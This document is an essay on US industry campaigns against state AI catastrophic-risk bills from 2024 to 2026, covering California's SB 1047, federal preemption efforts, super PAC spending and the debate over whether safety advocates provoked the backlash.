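# Industry Campaigns Against State AI Safety Laws, 2024 to 2026, and What Provoked Them

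## The first catastrophic-risk bill and the campaigns that followed

Between 2024 and 2026, technology investors and AI companies in the United States organised against a handful of catastrophic-risk bills in state legislatures. These bills impose duties on developers of the most powerful AI models to help prevent mass-casualty events or similarly severe harm. Opponents lobbied in state capitals, pressed Congress for a law overriding the states, and from August 2025 raised money for election campaigns, some of it to defeat legislators who had written such bills. California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first of these bills to reach a governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

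There are two main explanations for the scale of the industry's response. One is that it was provoked by safety advocates, the groups and funders that campaign for catastrophic-risk bills. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence and argument how to do the most good. The other is that an industry with this much money at stake would have organised against state regulation whoever proposed it. Either way, the account starts with SB 1047, because blaming the advocates requires pointing to something they did, and the bill was their first large attempt at a state law.

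### What SB 1047 required

At the time, state AI laws dealt mostly with harm from AI systems in everyday use. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) cites Utah's rule that generative AI systems must tell consumers they are synthetic, and Colorado's law against discrimination by high-risk systems. SB 1047 would have applied while a company was still building the model.

It also applied to very few companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, or trained it further on additional data, came under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year,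 while the dollar amounts rose only with inflation. A start-up that spent less than these sums had none of the duties the bill placed on a "developer". Complaints on behalf of start-ups therefore had to rest on indirect effects, such as the risk that a start-up would build a product on another company's model and that company might then have to shut the model down.

The harm that a developer had to guard against was "critical harm". The bill listed three kinds and added a clause for others of comparable severity:

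- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

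The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

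Other duties continued after release. From 1 January 2026 a developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These were events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

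Liability depended on whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similarly powerful models. The Attorney General could sue for damages and court orders. A developer that broke the safety rules could face civil penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 percent. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those caps were $10 million and $30 million, not including damages.

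The whistleblower provisions applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop employees or contractors from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that it was breaking the law, or punish them for it. The provisions also protected warnings that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small to fall under the bill's other rules.

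### Who wrote it and who paid

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which many safety advocates read and whose author considers himself one, bases its account on anonymous sources on the bill's side. It quotes a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. The blogger adds that a former girlfriend of his explained AI risk to Wiener around that time and later heard that Wiener had taken it to heart.

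In California, the outside organisations that champion a bill are called its sponsors. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which responded jointly to the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of a research group founded by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Encode Justice, now called Encode, is a youth organisation started by teenagers. Economic Security California Action belongs to Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wants the benefits of AI to be widely shared. It contributed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford their own. Astral Codex Ten treats it as an outsider to the safety movement and guesses that somebody made a deal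 to combine two wish lists in one bill. The coalition for a catastrophic-risk bill therefore included people whose main concern was something else from the start.

The groups' funding is harder to trace than their sponsorship. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder with roots in effective altruism, was a major funder of the Center for AI Safety. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, do much of their giving through the foundation, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The Center ran research projects as well as lobbying, so a grant to it was not a payment for SB 1047. Opponents also raised Hendrycks's equity in an AI company. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave up about $20 million of it after critics called it a conflict of interest.

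By 2026 the sums were much larger, and some of the money came from an AI company. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a political funding group that supports candidates who favour stricter AI rules, spent more than $63 million on that year's elections, according to the group's own figures. Its backers include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei. Anthropic is also one of the few firms that a bill like SB 1047 would regulate, and it gave that bill measured support in 2024 after Wiener adopted some of the amendments it had asked for.

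### Passage and veto

According to Bustamante, in a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the bill was introduced on 7 February 2024 and first passed the Senate on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the March version, which already included safeguards against critical harm, a state body to oversee developers and a public computing cluster. On 15 August, after advice from industry, Wiener amended the bill heavily, dropping a planned Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. Kohler adds that the amendments narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred and replaced "reasonable assurance" with the easier standard of "reasonable care".

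The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate, which had to vote again on the new text, passed it 30 to 9 the next day. Senate votes against the bill had risen from one to nine, even though amendments over the summer had made it milder. The most likely reason is the campaign against the bill by Google, Meta, OpenAI, venture investors and trade associations.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill decided which models to regulate. He wrote that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he allowed that a California-only approach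 might be justified if Congress did nothing. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

The bill's supporters did not believe Newsom's stated reason for the veto. The blog Astral Codex Ten objected that nobody in the debate had asked for stricter rules on small models, and it attributed the veto to Newsom's debts to donors, above all the investor Ron Conway. That claim rests on anonymous supporters of the bill and on Conway's known closeness to the governor. This evidence shows that Conway had access to Newsom, but not that he decided the outcome. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener emphasized that companies building extremely powerful technology still faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

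### Preemption, super PACs and political nonprofits

After the veto the argument moved to Congress and then to elections, which brought in three instruments that need explaining.

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that it applies where a state law conflicts with a federal one, or where Congress means to regulate a whole field by itself. Congress can also name the state laws that may no longer apply, which is called express preemption. The moratorium proposed in 2025 was express preemption that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years, with no new federal AI rules to replace them.

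The industry usually argues for preemption by pointing to a "patchwork," its word for many differing state AI laws in force at once. Frazier and Thierer, who are sympathetic to the moratorium, illustrate the patchwork with two catastrophic-risk bills then pending in New York and Illinois. But the moratorium covered almost any state law aimed specifically at AI.

Preemption comes in stronger and weaker forms. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within fifteen days, while one state required reports within three days and another allowed thirty. If the federal law barred all state reporting rules, it would override both. Floor preemption overrides only weaker state laws, so only the three-day rule would remain in force. Deadlines are easy to rank. It is much harder to say whether a state law that requires audits but doesn't protect whistleblowers is stricter than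 a federal law that does the reverse, and a court would probably have to decide.

The dispute over preemption has been about what Congress would put in place of the state laws and whether the president can act without Congress. Safety advocates have not opposed preemption itself. SB 1047 included a clause that made it yield wherever federal law preempted it, and Kohler reports that Wiener said he would welcome strong federal legislation that preempted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and cut off states with "onerous" ones from certain federal broadband funds. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate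 state laws. Such an order can make a state law expensive to keep, but the law remains in force until a court strikes it down or a statute overrides it.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. In practice, it buys its own advertisements for or against a candidate. It reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes their names.

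A political nonprofit does not have to publish its donors' names. Most are "social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which may lobby freely and spend part of their money on elections. Such a group can also give to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit but not its donors. Political networks often run both kinds of organisation. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), a newsletter piece that draws on the Intercept's analysis of federal filings, describes the industry network Leading the Future as having a main super PAC, one affiliate for Democratic candidates and one for Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI that can run issue advertisements without disclosing who paid for them. The newsletter adds that the campaign for tougher rules has a transparency problem of its own.

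### Chronology

Most of the federal dates below come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and the election results come from NDTV Profit. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its allies call start-ups "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the largest technology companies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Scott Wiener attends the San Francisco "A.I. salons" where he gets the idea for SB 1047 |
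| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 in the California Senate |
| July 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz publishes its "Little Tech" agenda |
| 28–29 August 2024 | Both houses of the California legislature pass the amended SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes it |
| 22 May 2025 | The US House passes a budget bill that contains the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium |
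| August 2025 | The industry super PAC network Leading the Future launches |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws |
| June 2026 | Alex Bores, who wrote New York's catastrophic-risk law, the RAISE Act, loses a congressional primary after Leading the Future spends $8 million against him |
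| 23 July 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the largest AI developers that would preempt some state rules |
| 3 November 2026 | Wiener wins a seat in the US House, and Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan publishes an outline that changes the FRONTIER Act to floor preemption |

The proposals in Congress shrank. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers tried again to block enforcement of state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Seven months later, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would last three years, compared with ten for the moratorium. Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes,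 according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At the start of December 2026, Congress had still passed no general AI law. At a panel in Washington that week, a Utah Republican legislator objected even to the shorter term, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

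### What "provoked" can mean

In the table, the bill comes before the super PAC, which fits the claim that safety advocates provoked the industry. This order fits the rival claim equally well, because AI companies were also growing richer over those years and states were passing AI laws of every kind. Saying that advocacy provoked a campaign can mean that it caused the campaign, made it happen sooner, enlarged it or determined its targets.

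All four are comparisons with what the industry would have done if safety advocates had not pushed catastrophic-risk bills. The dozen or so AI bills that Newsom signed in 2024 would still have become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed, Broadband Breakfast reports. Few of these were about catastrophic risk, so companies that objected to a patchwork of state laws would still have faced one.

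An invented example illustrates the four meanings. Some investors set up a super PAC in 2025 with $100 million, and it spends $10 million to defeat a legislator who wrote a catastrophic-risk bill. If the investors would have stayed out of politics without such bills, advocacy caused the campaign. If they would have set up the same super PAC in 2027, advocacy brought it forward by two years. If they would have set it up in 2025 with $40 million, advocacy enlarged it by $60 million. If they would have raised the same $100 million in 2025 but spent the $10 million against the author of a privacy bill, advocacy changed only the target.

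The Alex Bores case is strong evidence that catastrophic-risk bills affected whom the network targeted, but weak evidence that they caused or enlarged the network. A national super PAC probably would not have spent $8 million against a New York state legislator in a primary if he had not written the RAISE Act. However, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, so the Bores race took no more than about 15 percent of it. According to NDTV Profit, much of the remainder went to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. Showing that the bills caused or enlarged the network would require explaining that spending too.

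Each meaning also needs different evidence. The evidence on whether advocacy caused a campaign is how the same companies and investors responded to rules that safety advocates had no part in. The evidence on timing is when donors committed money and what was pending in the legislatures at the time. The effect on size is the hardest to establish, because it requires a guess at what an industry this rich would spend on politics without the threat of catastrophic-risk bills, and the nearest comparisons are other industries.

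Safety advocates have also counter-mobilised, meaning they organised politically in response to a campaign that threatened them. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, and NDTV Profit reports that his defeat mobilised safety advocates further.

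## The view that safety advocates provoked the industry

In August 2024, a few weeks before Newsom's veto, the writer Brian Chau made an early version of this argument in the libertarian magazine Reason. *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* argued that the safety movement had gained its influence by "exploiting a political vacuum". In Chau's account, academics and companies had "little reason" to approach legislators before SB 1047, so legislators heard mainly from groups such as the Center for AI Safety, which warned of human extinction. The bill then showed researchers and founders that politicians took those warnings seriously. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, and Andreessen Horowitz each gathered more than a hundred start-ups' signatures against the bill.

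Dean Ball, a policy analyst who also opposed the bill, gave his account of how the vacuum arose in the online magazine Pirate Wires. He wrote that after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, policymakers agreed that they had to do something about AI but did not know what. Almost all the groups then working on AI policy had leaders from the safety movement, he wrote, and legislators turned to them because they were "the only ones who showed up". Chau reprinted long passages of the piece in his newsletter, From the New World. In them, Ball calls Dan Hendrycks the intellectual force behind SB 1047 and says Open Philanthropy had granted Hendrycks's Center nearly $10 million by the time Wiener turned to it.

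There is more evidence of the vacuum in Sacramento than in Washington. From autumn 2023, as Ball himself recounts, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, convened "Insight Forums" with more than 150 participants, including start-ups, venture capitalists and the largest technology companies. The industry was therefore making its case to Congress months before Wiener introduced his bill. But it was not yet fighting regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation in May 2023, and Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, found that the opponents of SB 1047 included companies and people who had earlier called for rules. That change of position is some of the best evidence for Chau's side. It is weaker evidence if the earlier requests committed them to little, or if Altman wanted rules that would hold back smaller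 rivals, as some people suspected at the time.

Ball concludes that the Center and Hendrycks "drafted the bill in all but name". But Nathan Calvin, then the Center's senior policy counsel, said the Center set up its lobbying arm after many inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener. Wiener already wanted a bill when he came looking for help, and he might have found that help elsewhere.

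### What the bill's backers said about the reaction

The reaction surprised the people behind the bill. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," Wiener told Goldman in July 2024, days after he published a letter answering what he called inaccurate and inflammatory statements by Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the three sponsors, said he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive because his group tried to pick "super-reasonable issues".

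Chau quoted Wiener's remark as evidence that the backlash had caught Wiener off guard, which is a fair reading. The remark is weaker evidence of what caused the backlash. Wiener was describing a division between two camps, which he compared to the gangs in West Side Story, and those camps were already hostile to each other in 2023. He could have been surprised by opponents who would have fought any such bill.

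Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". He had helped write it, so he had an interest in blaming the opposition on something other than its text. The amendments of August 2024 provide a rough test of his claim. They moved Anthropic, whose chief executive had said in June that this kind of regulation was premature, to measured support. But they did little to calm the rest of the opposition, and more senators voted against the milder bill than against the earlier version.

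Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, think the bill became a "lightning rod" partly because its first draft contained arguably extraneous provisions, such as the perjury penalty, and unfamiliar legal language that could have had far-reaching effects on open models, whose weights anyone may download. If they are right, the advocates made the fight larger than it had to be. Fortune (2024) reported that the prospect of the bill passing set off an intense lobbying campaign. That is almost certainly true, but it is true of most bills that an industry dislikes, and it does not show whether the same companies would have lobbied Congress and become involved in elections without the bill.

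Some advocates reconsidered their strategy after the veto. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has ties to effective altruism, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind a much broader AI bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. A narrow bill had failed, and he worried that the coalition behind it had been too small. He did not suggest that it had provoked anyone unnecessarily.

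### Ball's warning, and the claims that came later

The day after the veto, Ball quoted Wiblin's question in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought Newsom was right to veto the bill. Its supporters often called it light-touch, but Ball wrote that it was "sweeping" and that the public had hardly discussed major parts of it, such as the duty on data centres to identify their customers. He warned the safety movement against an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. Encode Justice had already recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the cause, and some of them, according to Ball, dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk altogether.

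The rest of the post is friendlier than that phrase suggests. Ball called the safety movement a long-term friend of anyone who wants technology to transform the world for the better. He proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller questions, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and expected something sensible to come of any of them. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, went some way in that direction with rules on transparency and whistleblowers. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, while that milder bill was still before the legislature, so the advocates' moderation did not keep the investors out of elections.

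Ball's post doesn't mention federal preemption or super PACs, and Chau's article came before either campaign. Chau thought the danger was passing, because lawmakers in both parties had become more optimistic about AI within six months of the bill's introduction. This makes it harder to explain the scale of the later campaigns by fear of the movement alone. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Leading the Future network started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.

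Those names are the strongest link between the bill and the super PAC. Andreessen Horowitz had organised start-ups against SB 1047, OpenAI had opposed it, and the bill's supporters blamed Conway for the veto. People who had beaten one bill together could easily have decided to pay for a permanent organisation. But they are also among the people with the most money in AI, so they would probably have donated to any political fund the industry set up, whatever the reason.

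David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", made a more direct accusation in October 2025. He called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" and accused it of regulatory capture, which means using regulation to gain an advantage over competitors (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws two months later, so the accusation shows how one of the administration's leading voices on AI explained the state bills shortly before the order. It is a poor account of where the bills came from, because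 few of that year's state AI bills were about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic had hesitated over SB 1047, the best-known bill on that subject.

Dossier's September 2026 commentary *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* states the provocation view outright. It says that "doomers", the opponents' word for people who fear an AI catastrophe, met "remarkably little resistance" until they overreached with that month's campaign to slow the development of the most powerful models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined the campaign with an essay. But the campaign cannot have awakened the opposition, which had been spending since 2025. By September 2026 the Senate had already voted on the moratorium and Leading the Future was a year old.

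### Industry statements that name the movement

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, attacked safety advocates more than seven months before SB 1047 existed. In June 2023 he published a 7,000-word essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the firm's website. It described "AI risk" as an apocalyptic cult. He also borrowed economists' distinction, drawn from the history of Prohibition, between "Baptists", who sincerely want a reform, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it. He wrote that some safety researchers were Bootleggers because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them "to be doomers".

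He explained his motive on a podcast later that month. He said a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals, and demands for regulation had grown to the point where he felt he "couldn't just let that continue", according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). This is valuable evidence for the provocation view because one of the industry's later political funders said public alarm had moved him to act when he had no state bill to defeat and no candidate to support.

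The essay also weakens the view, because extinction was only the first of several fears that Andreessen attacked. He gave comparable attention to predictions of mass unemployment and to people who wanted to restrict AI output on grounds of hate speech or misinformation, whom he called the "thought police". He wrote that he had had a "front row seat" for the same fight over social media. He would have had opponents in AI policy even if nobody had ever lobbied about extinction.

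Later public statements are more guarded. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework for AI. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), that the group supported consumer protection "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers". He did not say who the gatekeepers were, but the phrase fits the safety movement better than it fits privacy legislators. The group was cruder during a $10 million push for preemption, when, according to Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption*, it took to calling a major safety organisation "the Germans" because of an inaccurate location label on X. Leicht adds that the group's actual arguments were not unreasonable and that it accepted the need for some federal framework.

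Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration had also attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the California legislature, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was by then general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees and was campaigning for the bill. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he made the episode public in October and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics.

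The subpoena was part of OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk, who was suing the company over its nonprofit mission and governance. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi, who is hostile to OpenAI, reprints all nine requests. Most concern Musk or his attempt to buy the company, but one covers all of Encode's funders and another covers "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

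Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's support for Musk and its undisclosed funding raised legitimate questions about whether a competitor was backing the group. He wrote that subpoenas were routine and that lawyers always begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. According to The Decoder, he also said that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on aligning it with other standards. Those comments included a letter to Newsom asking the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements.

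Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk but not fully for the request about SB 53. He also weakened his explanation by writing that OpenAI had long been asking who paid for Encode's work on both the lawsuit and the bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin says that OpenAI never answered Encode's objection.

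Still, the targets were linked by their criticism of OpenAI, not by SB 53. The company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Kwon published that subpoena to show that it did not mention the bill. In it, OpenAI asked about its own governance and investors, because Johnston had campaigned against the company's plan to restructure itself. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI regarded some of the bill's advocates as adversaries, possibly allied with a competitor, but weak evidence that their bills drew the company into politics.

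### The precedent of the 1970s

A well-known historical model for the idea that reformers can awaken a passive industry comes from *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), in which the political scientist David Vogel traced the power of American business over three decades. According to the summary in Kirkus Reviews (1989), environmental and consumer groups, including Ralph Nader's, overtook organised labour as industry's main antagonists during the boom of the 1960s. They persuaded Congress to pass laws on clean air and water, toxic substances, and safety on the roads and at work. Companies responded by forming political action committees, hiring many more lobbyists and pressing their case more effectively, and Congress later softened some of the environmental and car-safety rules. Waldman's review of the book, also titled *Fluctuating Fortunes*, describes business before these defeats as "sleepy",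 relying on old friendships with a few powerful lawmakers.

The historian Benjamin Waterhouse found a similar mood in the archives of employers' associations. In *Reviving the Voice of Business*, he writes that business groups mobilized in the early 1970s out of a "sense of besiegement" by hostile political and cultural forces. Chau's account follows the same pattern of counter-mobilization, with the Center for AI Safety in Nader's place.

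The comparison fails in two ways. First, Vogel argues that business is politically strongest when its economic power is under threat, and its influence in Washington grew in the stagnation that followed the 1973 oil embargo, whereas AI companies organised during a boom. Second, business in the 1970s was responding to laws that Congress had passed, whereas the investors built a national political network after Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047. An industry that organises so early is unlikely to have been politically inactive, although it may have learned from what happened to other industries.

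Historians also dispute the 1970s story. In a Princeton dissertation, Joe Conley argues that the standard account wrongly portrays business as caught off guard by environmentalism and on the defensive until late in the decade. He writes that affected industries were already on the offensive while the environmental laws were passing, for example by pressing for ever higher standards of scientific proof, which could delay regulation for years. If Conley is right, reformers changed the scale and methods of existing opposition, and the precedent gives less support to the view that SB 1047 created industry opposition.

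### What the view predicts

If safety advocates provoked the industry, AI companies and investors should have done little to resist regulation before 2024 and much more soon afterwards. The Senate forums are consistent with this, because attending a meeting is different from running a campaign. Andreessen's essay is harder to reconcile with it, since the essay was an open attempt to stop regulation. One could reply that safety advocates provoked the essay too, with their public warnings in the spring of 2023. That is reasonable, but it makes the provocation a debate instead of a bill, and advocates could hardly have avoided a debate.

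If this view is right, the industry should also have concentrated its effort on catastrophic-risk bills. The Bores race in New York is weaker evidence of this than the total spending on it suggests. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Intercept, puts primary spending by Leading the Future and Public First at $50.7 million, of which $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went on the Bores race. That sum combines spending for and against him, and by NDTV Profit's figures most of it supported him, so safety advocates accounted for much of the concentration.

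The moratorium fits this view less well because it was so broad. An industry that minded only catastrophic-risk bills could have asked Congress to override only those. One answer is that a coalition, once organised, asks for everything it can get. That may well be true, but it makes the view hard to test, because no demand would then be too broad to count as a response to SB 1047.

Finally, if safety advocates provoked the industry, its messages should be aimed at them, and many are, as the statements above show. But an industry may name an enemy because having one is useful, whatever its reasons for spending the money. The Los Angeles Times cites a Pew survey in which 58 percent of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Arguing against regulation itself is therefore unpopular, and arguing against a small group of "doomers" with strange beliefs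 is probably easier.

Leading the Future's messages to different audiences support the objection. It planned to talk to midterm voters about economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant not mentioning AI. Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, cast China as the villain in a campaign in which marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, written by a critic of the industry, reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project connected the nonprofit to two X accounts that appeared to take opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", posed as a safety advocate and posted violent imagery. Johnston is not a neutral investigator, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before. If the connection is real,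 somebody working for the network was posing as the kind of extremist its allies complained about.

The hostility may still be sincere. Andreessen's 2023 remarks sound like conviction, and a campaigner can believe in an enemy and also find it useful. The statements are good evidence of whom these men disliked, but much weaker evidence that the dislike motivated the spending. The firms' conduct towards other people's rules is a better guide to their motives.

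## The view that the industry would have organised anyway

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist and critic of the AI industry, thinks the industry needed no provocation. He made the case most plainly in Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, published after the veto of SB 1047: "By and large, the artificial intelligence industry does not want to be regulated." He wrote that companies especially did not want to be liable for harm their models caused, and SB 1047 used liability to enforce its rules. He argued that insiders could not say this openly, so they made other arguments, often against versions of the bill that did not exist.

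Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, written six weeks before the veto, bases his case on the gap between what the companies had said and what they did. AI executives had talked about the need for regulation and warned of extinction, but Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government. Microsoft was officially neutral, though one of its lobbyists told Lovely it would prefer a national law. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, also opposed the bill. Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California, told Lovely the industry was "allergic to regulation because they've never been meaningfully regulated". Chau took the same change of position as a sign that the bill had alarmed people who were previously relaxed,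 whereas Lovely thought the earlier statements were insincere.

Lovely uses liability to answer the suspicion that large AI companies want regulation in order to keep out rivals. In *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, a post in his newsletter Obsolete, he concedes that a licensing system might favour established companies, but adds that "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". Anthropic's conduct in 2024 does not quite fit this. In its letter on SB 1047, it asked the legislature to give up most enforcement before harm occurred. In exchange, a developer would share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to a catastrophe. So one of the firms that the bill covered preferred liability to supervision. The letter supports Lovely's broader claim that companies resist binding rules better than it supports his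 claim about which rules they like least.

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, similarly attribute the push for preemption to "conservative ideology, cash, and China" in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). Companies and investors had promoted the patchwork argument for years, they write, and hoped it would also win them federal bailouts and energy subsidies. They reject the argument because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local rules, and AI companies already comply with European rules that are much heavier than anything the states have passed.

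The article's list of motives doesn't include safety advocates. It reports Vice President J.D. Vance's stated worry that "progressive" states would control AI's future, which fits laws on discrimination at least as well as laws on catastrophe. But it is an opinion article about the moratorium and the executive order, and it infers motives from who stood to gain. It offers no evidence about when any company decided to act.

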